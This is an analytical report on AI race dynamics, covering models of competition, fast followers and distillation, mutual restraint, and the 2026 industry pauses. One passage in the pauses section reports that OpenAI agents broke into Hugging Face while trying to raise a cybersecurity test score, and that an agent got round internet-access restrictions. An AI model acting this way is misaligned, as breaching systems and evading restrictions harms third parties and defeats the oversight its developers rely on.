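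Gan assumed that three labs would use half their chips for research, then set the size of the contest to produce that result. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months that three racing labs take both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't measure how competitive AI companies really are.

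The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs' disregard for harm to others. A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent. Removing the contest first achieves 91 percent of that reduction, but removing it second achieves only 39 percent. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

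When Gan averages the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction if the starting risk is 75 percent, but 44 percent if it is 25 percent. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, he can explain why labs use half their chips for research without any contest. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume such a rapid takeoff.

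In the table, Gan also assumes that adding a lab divides a given amount of danger into smaller parts. When he instead assumes that each lab brings its own fixed danger, the demanded cut is about 7.5 points with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each lab may race a little less hard in a larger field. Total risk still rises as labs are added, up to the five he calculates, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

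If every lab instead published every finding at once, the number of labs would stop mattering. No lab could get ahead, and all research would advance one shared frontier, so each lab would face the full danger its own work added. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the competition.

### Mergers and limits on resources

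If splitting a pool makes a race more dangerous, mergers are the obvious remedy, but their effect depends on how many firms remain. In the illustration, going from five firms to four lowers the risk by about one point, and going from three to two lowers it by five. In Gan's scenario, the first merger doesn't change the risk, and the second cuts it from 75 percent to 53. Mergers in a crowded field therefore achieve little unless they continue until very few developers remain, and one country's mergers would leave foreign developers in the race. These figures exclude the benefits customers lose when competition disappears, which Dziuda acknowledges are often real.

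Limiting chips or money is harder to judge, because its effect on risk reverses at the critical number of competitors, and nobody knows what that number is for AI. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The order matters because the same support would raise the risk if given to a crowded field. In either case, the support would make AGI arrive sooner.

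*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that, among equal developers, more expensive computing power promotes safety only if performance scales faster than safety as developers put more into each. If safety scales faster, a price rise does more harm to safety than to performance. The answer therefore also depends on how safety and performance scale, which may change from one generation of models to the next.

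Requiring more safety work avoids that problem, but labs still have a motive to race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 percent of its chips to 25 percent, the labs increase their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent. The risk falls from 75 percent to 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent if a common rule also controlled speed. He expects the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 to have the same weakness, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

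### A cautious entrant

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a developer can help if the new developer is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris says such a project helps because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. The school adds that Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

Tan's comparison shows how a careful rival could make other developers less inclined to deploy first. Suppose a private developer's AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a public project with a 90 percent chance will deploy if the developer waits. With D = 200 and I = 10, the developer now goes first only if V is above 180, instead of 20, because letting the public project win makes disaster less likely. This works only if the careful project would be next to deploy. A private developer with a reckless firm close behind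 has little reason to wait.

In the illustration with two private firms, a public project must be very careful to avoid raising the overall risk. The firms initially put 20 percent into speed. If a public project with equal resources joins and puts in 10 percent, the firms raise their share to 22 percent, and the overall risk stays at about 20 percent. If the project puts in 18 percent, the risk rises to 22 percent, even though the project is more careful than either firm was before it joined. With five private firms, a project at 10 percent lowers the risk from 29 percent to 27 percent, almost entirely because it sometimes wins.

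*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports the same pattern for subsidies. Supporting a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its competitors typically makes the field safer, but supporting one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes it less safe. Having more resources also helps. In the illustration, a public project that had four times a private firm's resources and devoted only 5 percent of them to speed would cut the risk from 20 percent to 17 percent with two private firms, and from 29 percent to 25 percent with five.

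A private firm could take the cautious role itself. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, whether rivals also slow down after one lab slows slightly depends on the number of labs. With two labs, the other always slows. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and with five, only if it is worth more than fifteen times. Otherwise they speed up. When one of three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of their chips used for research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would bring.

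A public project may find it easier to stay cautious than a company with investors, but a government that saw its project falling behind might order it to hurry. The project would then be an ordinary third competitor, which in the illustration raises the risk from 20 percent to 25 percent.

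## Fast followers, shrinking leads and the value of being first

A fast follower is a developer that advances with fewer resources by learning from or copying those ahead. The more fast followers there are, and the better they copy, the sooner a leader loses its advantage. Being first is then worth less, so developers have less reason to hurry, but the leader also has less time for precautions.

### Why copying might calm a race

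Suppose an advance earns 10 units a month for 24 months. If nobody can copy it, the first of two developers to make it earns 240 units and the other earns nothing. If the other can copy it after six months, and they split the income from then on, the first earns 150 and the second 90, so winning is worth only 60 units more than losing. In Tullock's contest, each developer would spend 60 units trying to win if copying were impossible, but only 15 if the other could copy the advance after six months.

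Copying also makes permanent domination less likely. A leader whose rivals will catch up in six months has only that long to turn its advantage into lasting power, and the rivals already have strong systems to resist with. The deterrence Baum and colleagues described likewise requires several parties strong enough to retaliate.

The premise that leads are short has support. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and estimated that open models lag by three to six months. In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Thorbecke (2026) doubts that a handful of American companies can contain knowledge that engineers worldwide have reason to learn.

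Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's for about a decade, while building up chip production and competing in applications such as robots and drones. A country that expects to do well in second place has little reason to race for first. The essay adds that this attitude depends on China's leaders not believing in superintelligence, since they would otherwise worry much more about a two-year gap.

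The argument that fast followers calm races assumes that being a few months behind will remain a modest disadvantage. If the capability of the best systems doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to a month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Copying might also stop working then. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers at Chinese labs suggest self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that copiers won't have.

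### Why a thin lead can be dangerous

A small lead limits the precautions the leader can take, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. For example, a developer with a two-month lead cannot spend three months testing before a release and still stay in front.

Anthropic wants American policy to secure a commanding lead by 2028, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest with China. It has a commercial interest in that policy, which would hold back companies that sell cheaper models. A lead also gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader may use that time to get further ahead instead. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that the leader may never feel far enough ahead to be cautious.

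Copying also spreads dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to match it within months. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the White House set up what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models because of the damage Mythos could do in cyberattacks. American licences don't bind Chinese developers, which mostly publish their models.

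Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations cited a joint American and British government assessment that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Six months is enough for defenders to find and repair many weaknesses with the leading model before followers can exploit them, but a shorter lag would give them less time. For now, the size of the best open models limits who can misuse them. K3 is about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

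### When catching up makes a race safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that a narrower gap between rivals can raise or lower the risk. They model two states competing to be the first to use a technology that could harm both. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and may rise one level each period. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Below that, a state can wait or use the technology early. Using the most capable version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but a weaker version that it understands better is safer. Each state loses 1 unit of utility in a disaster and e units if its rival wins, where e measures the enmity between them.

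Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait for the safe version, each will lose the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. Let p be the chance that using the weaker version now settles the race, by victory or disaster, and let d be the chance of disaster alone. A state uses the weaker version early if p × e/2 is greater than d.

A state at level 1 facing a rival at level 2 has more to gain from a gamble. If it expects to lose by waiting, it stands to lose e, so it gambles when p × e is greater than d. But its d is higher, because it can only build a version at the limit of its knowledge.

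The table uses figures from one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which the chance of disaster is 1 percent for the better-understood version and 11 percent at the limit of a state's knowledge. It also assumes p is 14 percent. The last two columns give the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | One state ahead | Both level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

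At an enmity of 0.1, nobody uses the technology until it is safe. At 0.5, the laggard holds back, and the level race is riskier by a tiny fraction of a point. At 0.9, the laggard gambles because it considers losing almost as bad as disaster, even though nearly four in five of its attempts that settle the race end in disaster.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that catching up makes a race safer if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of winning. If either is low, the laggard doesn't gamble, and catching up usually raises the risk. A follower that starts far behind may therefore make the race more dangerous as it improves, and safer only once it is nearly level. Copying that narrows the gap without closing it could leave a follower in the most dangerous position for years. China's fast-follow strategy, if Astral Codex Ten describes it correctly, suggests that China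 is not yet desperate.

With three states, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards if enmity or the laggards' chances are low, and a three-way tie if both are high. For values in between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Stafford and colleagues suspect that further competitors would make a world without secrets more dangerous, because each would have less hope of winning with the safe version. If their reasoning for two level states is extended to n, the loss from waiting is e(n − 1)/n. At an enmity of 0.1 and the same figures as before, two or three level states wait until the technology is safe, but four don't.

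Followers can copy safety methods as well as capabilities, but in this model copying safety methods sometimes raises the overall risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard stays out if its version has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If its version is slightly safer than that, the laggard takes part and the overall risk jumps. A large improvement in safety still lowers the risk.

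### What rivals know, and what losers can do

Stafford's states can see each other's progress. In Armstrong's model, such knowledge was never safer than complete ignorance, but that model assumed the slightest advantage decided the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares two developers that know each other's capabilities with two that know only their own, and lets luck affect who wins. Knowing a rival's capability then makes the race more dangerous only if a small lead is very likely to win. When luck matters more, a developer gains less from taking shortcuts. Developers that can see they are far apart take many more precautions, while those that can't see the gap keep taking risks.

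Open models let everyone see what a developer can do, which often makes a race safer when luck plays a large part. But they also help laggards catch up, which gives more developers a close rival and so a reason to cut corners on safety.

The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. The risk rises as the loser's precautions count for more, because losers tend to be less capable developers that cut more corners, and because each developer relies on the other to be careful. Diffusion gives the loser's precautions more weight, since a model six months behind the frontier can still do harm. Diffusion may therefore make a race less intense and a disaster more likely.

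### How developers follow

The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Hindustan Times reports that in one study, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The same article cites Anthropic's finding that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

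Followers can also wait for the price of specialised training data to fall, read about techniques that have already worked, hire a rival's researchers or steal its secrets. A leader shows them what is worth building. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT persuaded its chief executive to bet on language models.

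AI developers learn from one another in more ways than Chinese companies copying American ones. Thorbecke recounts that Elon Musk told a federal court that distillation is "standard practice". Chan testified to a congressional committee that Z.ai and other Chinese labs have adopted a method DeepSeek developed to reduce the computing power and memory its models need. A new developer that publishes its work can therefore speed up several others.

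Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power can keep up. It finds little reason to expect them to invent faster, because experiments need computing power and the best-funded companies can hire the best researchers. Copying published ideas helps both leaders and followers. Distillation helps followers most, and may let them get similar results with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and the gains vary greatly from one test to another. Followers also still have to do large amounts of trial-and-error training themselves.

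### How far behind Chinese developers would be alone

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that the Chinese lag of six to seven months would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones. The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts with the roughly 16-fold American advantage in computing power, which should produce a lead of about 13 months, given how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. It then estimates from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

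A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Winning back half the lead is then equivalent to having four times the computing power, which is compatible with Epoch AI's "several-fold". Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave a similar proportion when he told Hindustan Times that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Astral Codex Ten puts a higher value on computing power, at one to two years for a tenfold advantage, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months.

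ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil rivals' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is one company's account, and it reached the public through a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase.

The weakest point of the ChinaTalk estimate is that it leaves no room for any advantage Chinese companies have in efficiency. The American computing advantage minus the gain from distillation already matches the observed gap almost exactly. ChinaTalk replies that American companies invent more, and that Chinese inventions spread to them as well. The headline figures also leave out the months that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private, for which ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

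In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of the gap between a leader and a follower. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. ChinaTalk's figures measure the first. A race depends more on the second, which is a forecast.

A better test may come soon. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But new American rules also restrict China's remote access to chips abroad, which supplies nearly a quarter of its computing power, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to know which change was responsible.

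### A three-month delay

ChinaTalk uses its estimates to argue that if America slowed down, China would too. The ratio above implies that American companies would lose only about three months of their lead if they halved their computing power. If they waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from in the meantime. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

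Suppose a leader is six months ahead and stops development for three months to work on safety. An independent rival continues at its usual pace, while a dependent rival can only copy the leader and reaches each level exactly six months after the leader did. The table gives the leader's advantage in months of progress.

| Months since the delay began | Independent rival | Dependent rival |
|---|---|---|
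| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |

The independent rival gains three months on the leader and keeps them. The dependent rival gains as much at first, because it is still learning from models the leader released before the delay, but between the sixth and ninth months it has nothing new to copy and the leader regains its full advantage. The two cases look identical for the first six months, so a government that saw the lead halve might order its companies to speed up just before the follower stalled.

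Now suppose the leader keeps developing but releases every model three months later than before. Its true lead over an independent rival stays at six months, though it appears to be only three months from the published models, while its true lead over a dependent rival grows to nine. This delay doesn't slow the frontier, so safety researchers get more time to test each model but no more time before the next one arrives.

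Real followers fall between the two cases. If Chinese companies would be 13 months behind on their own, they would reach today's American level in about 13 months at their usual pace, even with nothing new to copy. A pause longer than that would probably end America's lead, and a shorter one might too if Chinese companies build on what they have already copied.

### Followers and the spiral

In Richardson's equations, a dependent follower can raise a leader's effort as much as an independent rival can. Suppose the leader has an ambition (g) of 1, a restraint coefficient of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.5. Its effort settles at 1.5 whether it faces an independent rival whose effort is always 1 or a follower with no ambition of its own whose effort is always two-thirds of the leader's.

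A dependent follower amplifies changes in the leader's effort, whether the leader speeds up or slows down. If the leader's ambition falls by half, its effort falls to 1 against the independent rival, whose own effort doesn't change. Against the follower, the leader's effort falls to 0.75 and the follower's to 0.5. If the leader's ambition doubles instead, its effort rises to 2.5 against the independent rival and 3 against the follower.

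Several followers can start a runaway race even if none of them has any ambition. If the leader responds to their combined effort, efforts never settle once there are three or more followers, because the leader is reacting to copies of its own progress. If it responds only to the strongest follower, ten followers have the same effect as one.

A leader whose followers depend on distilling its models could slow the race by slowing down alone, although this wouldn't stop an independent rival. Blocking distillation might remove the leader's ability to do this. It lengthens the lead at first, but it also gives followers a reason to develop their own methods, as ByteDance has begun to do. If they succeed, they will no longer slow down when the leader does.

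## Restraint and agreement among few or many developers

A leader whose followers copy it may be able to slow a race by itself, but a leader with capable independent rivals needs them to hold back too. Adding developers can make this restraint harder to achieve, because each one may have more to gain by refusing to hold back, and there are more of them that might refuse.

### What a developer gains by breaking ranks

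Economists usually study mutual restraint as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose n equal firms share a market worth 100 units a year as long as they all hold back a risky product. A firm that releases the product takes the whole market for one year. The others then release theirs, and competition eliminates everyone's profits from then on.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a firm gives to profit a year from now compared with profit today. A firm that always holds back earns 100/n each year, which is worth 100/(n(1 − δ)) in total. A firm that breaks ranks earns 100 once. Holding back is therefore at least as good if:

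δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can sustain mutual restraint only if their discount factor, the weight they give to next period's payoff relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. Five firms need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. At 0.7, holding back is worth 167 units to each of two firms but only 67 to each of five. A firm that stops holding back gets 100 units, so the five would not keep to the agreement.

The time rivals take to respond matters as much as their number. Suppose firms give profit a year away a weight of 0.8 relative to profit today. If they need a year to notice a breach and respond, up to five firms can sustain restraint. If they need only three months, the weight on profit one response period away rises to about 0.95, and up to 18 firms can sustain it. If they need two years, the weight falls to 0.64 and only two can. The weight also falls if the race may end. With a one-year response time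 and a 50 percent chance each year that somebody will win the race for good, it drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and not even two firms will hold back.

The threshold rises with n only because a firm that breaks the agreement takes the entire market, which is n times its usual share. An AI developer may not have enough chips to serve all its rivals' customers. If it could at most double its sales, the threshold would be 0.5 for any number of firms. The original formula therefore fits a winner-take-all race to deploy first better than ordinary competition for customers.

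### One exception is enough

Restraint can also fail because somebody misjudges the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the best outcome for everyone. Each estimates whether a risky step would do more good than harm, and any of them can take it alone. The step therefore goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, and the larger the group, the further from the truth the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

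If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent for two developers, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. To keep the group's chance at 10 percent, each of ten developers would need an individual chance of about 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that members of such a group be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgment suggests.

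Developers don't decide independently, though. The table gives the chance that at least one goes ahead under four assumptions. Under each assumption, any given developer has a 10 percent chance of going ahead.

| Developers | Each goes ahead only when the others hold back | Independent | Half the time they all decide alike | They always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
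| 5 | 50% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Developers will tend to make the same decision if the same alarming evidence reaches all of them, but different decisions if each is most tempted to go ahead when the others have stopped, because it would then face no competition. In the second case, having more developers is even more dangerous than the usual calculation implies.

American developers partly fit the first pattern in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz saw no such change of mind in China. If developers think alike within each country but not between countries, nine of them may behave more like two independent decision-makers than nine.

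Differences between developers can also matter more than how many there are. If one of five developers has a 50 percent chance of going ahead and the others have a 1 percent chance each, the chance that at least one does is 52 percent. Adding five more developers with a 1 percent chance each raises it only to 54 percent.

### When the danger itself restrains

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms that both understand racing could ruin them, a case that neither the market game nor the unilateralist's curse covers. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. There is no risk while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk continues during a pause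 until safety research catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their choices depend on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs once capability exceeds safety.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the profits from advancing together outweigh the risk. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot. Between these limits, either can last. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, and assumes that the hazard does not depend on how far capability has outrun safety.

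| Hazard | What can last if progress is visible | Longest time a firm can hide its progress before pacing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing always fails |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 units of time |
| 1.2 | Pacing | No limit |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm has a small lead. If its rival will always race, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing to a safe pace until the rival catches up than by racing from the start. If the rival will slow down once it catches up, the leader does better by waiting. A firm facing the same danger may therefore race or pace, depending on what it expects its rival to do. Only a high hazard gives a leader reason to slow down, at least briefly, against a rival that never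 will.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less progress to stay safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two limits fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. But pacing has to start early. When capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm can abandon it and build a lead before its rival finds out. With g at 0.5, a firm that hides its progress for six months can gain the equivalent of three months' development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. Faster detection also strengthens restraint in the market game.

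The proof covers only two firms. The same reasoning extends to more if every firm sees a breach at once and responds by racing. If each new rival reduces a firm's profits as much as the first one did, the lower limit for n firms becomes (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β), which falls as firms are added. In the example, three firms would gain nothing by advancing together, so they could sustain pacing at any hazard. If only the strongest rival reduces a firm's profits, the limit stays the same for any number of firms.

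This result is the opposite of the market game's, where a newcomer reduces what each firm earns by holding back. In the extension, a newcomer reduces what each firm would earn in a race, so the threat of a race deters firms more. But the extension also assumes that every firm agrees on the hazard. If firms estimate it separately, a larger group is more likely to include one that thinks the hazard is low enough to justify racing.

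### Restraint in laboratory markets

Experiments give a less hopeful picture of large groups. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people act as firms in markets of two, three, four or five. In each of 25 rounds, every firm chose how much to produce, and higher total production lowered the price. Players in the same market couldn't talk to one another.

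A firm that holds back production is like a developer that shows restraint. Firms earn the most as a group when their combined output equals a monopolist's, but each can then gain by producing more. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, two firms together produce 1.33 times the monopoly amount, three firms produce 1.5 times, four produce 1.6 times, and five produce 1.67 times.

Some pairs kept production below the equilibrium level. Groups of three produced about the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never sustained restraint and often produced more than the equilibrium amount, in some cases nearly enough to eliminate profits. Behavior changed between two firms and four, so this evidence suggests that going from nine frontier developers to ten would matter far less than going from two to four.

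Unlike AI developers, the experiment's participants could not talk to each other, and they faced no shared catastrophe that might frighten them into holding back. Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) tested the effect of talking among firms that set prices. Groups of every size earned more when they could communicate, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Open discussion might therefore help a handful of developers hold back when they would otherwise fail to.

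### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can avoid being the only one to hold back by making its promise of restraint conditional. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

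Only the developer in front can have such a lead, so if all developers adopted the same condition, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and often none. Suppose developers are spread at random over a range of 12 months and a significant lead means at least three months. The leader would then have a significant lead 56 percent of the time with two developers, 24 percent with five and 8 percent with nine. In June 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by less than a month, so no developer would have met the condition.

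The condition exists because a company that stops while a less careful rival passes it may lose income and influence without making the world safer. But every rival can reason the same way, and a newcomer can release the leader from its promise just by getting close behind, without making any decision about safety.

Other promises take effect only if everyone joins. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post whose author had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, a promise that requires all of them takes effect 80 percent of the time with one rival, 41 percent with four and 17 percent with eight. Requiring only six of the eight to agree would raise the 17 percent to 80 percent, but would leave up to two developers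 free to race.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Keeping this promise would remove a competitor from the race at its most dangerous stage. If several developers were nearly level, however, more than one project might qualify at once, or OpenAI might decide that none was careful enough.

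### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that competitive pressure discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support the tools for a joint slowdown, but not for the slowdown itself. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The two developers in the opening example, which both cut their testing, faced a similar dilemma.

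That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and says the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused more work after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, and on 28 September it halted the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

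Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said the delay probably erased much of its lead of several months. After incidents of its own, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. So both leading companies had already slowed some of their work when Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

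Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security.

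Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Whether Chinese developers would slow down anyway depends on how much they learn from American models.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for laws to control the pace, though he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would also delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei attributed it to higher standards, not to any particular incident.

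Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes their proposal as a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would raise in stages as they proved they could manage the risks. They also wanted the industry to agree on common rules so that a cautious company wouldn't lose to a reckless one. In this account, they neither announced a matching delay nor explained what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

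The table separates what developers said from what they delayed.

| Developer | Response to calls for pacing | Its own reported delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Claude Mythos; some summer training; pretraining of its next model |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and later proposed limits in stages | Several training pauses; GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google | Agreed with the direction | None reported |
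| Meta | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown | One model |
| xAI | Agreed, but expected research to continue | None reported |
| Chinese developers | No endorsement reported | None reported |

No company presented a delay as a response to a rival's delay. The clearest case of one developer matching another was OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which would help verify a slowdown but doesn't itself slow development. Even that step has proved difficult. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

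There is no smaller field to compare with, so it isn't possible to tell from the year's events whether there were too many developers for an agreement. The fullest exchange was between the two leading companies, which fits the laboratory finding that pairs cooperate most easily. But OpenAI had also caused the year's best-known incident, which gave it another reason to accept outside evaluators.

A six-week delay also lets few competitors catch up. In the June ranking, a developer six weeks behind the leader would still have been second, since the third developer was about five months behind. If several others had been only a month behind, the same delay would have dropped it several places. When a developer decides whether to delay a single model, the number of rivals close enough to benefit may matter more than the number at the frontier.

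### Whether the delays were real, and costly

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's November delay directly. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

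The delay also stopped only part of Anthropic's work. The company continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time, and it had released two new models three weeks earlier. But it reassigned dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other staff, according to UA.News. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

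Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced. But an index provider added the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. AI shares had fallen in September, when an industry-wide slowdown seemed possible.

If investors, customers and staff reward caution, restraint needs no agreement. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. More developers could help here, because a worried engineer with offers from six companies has more power over each of them than one with a single offer.

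Amodei acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi replies that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices are still far from adequate. The hiring story comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, and no one has measured how often rivals changed anything as a result.

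### Competition law

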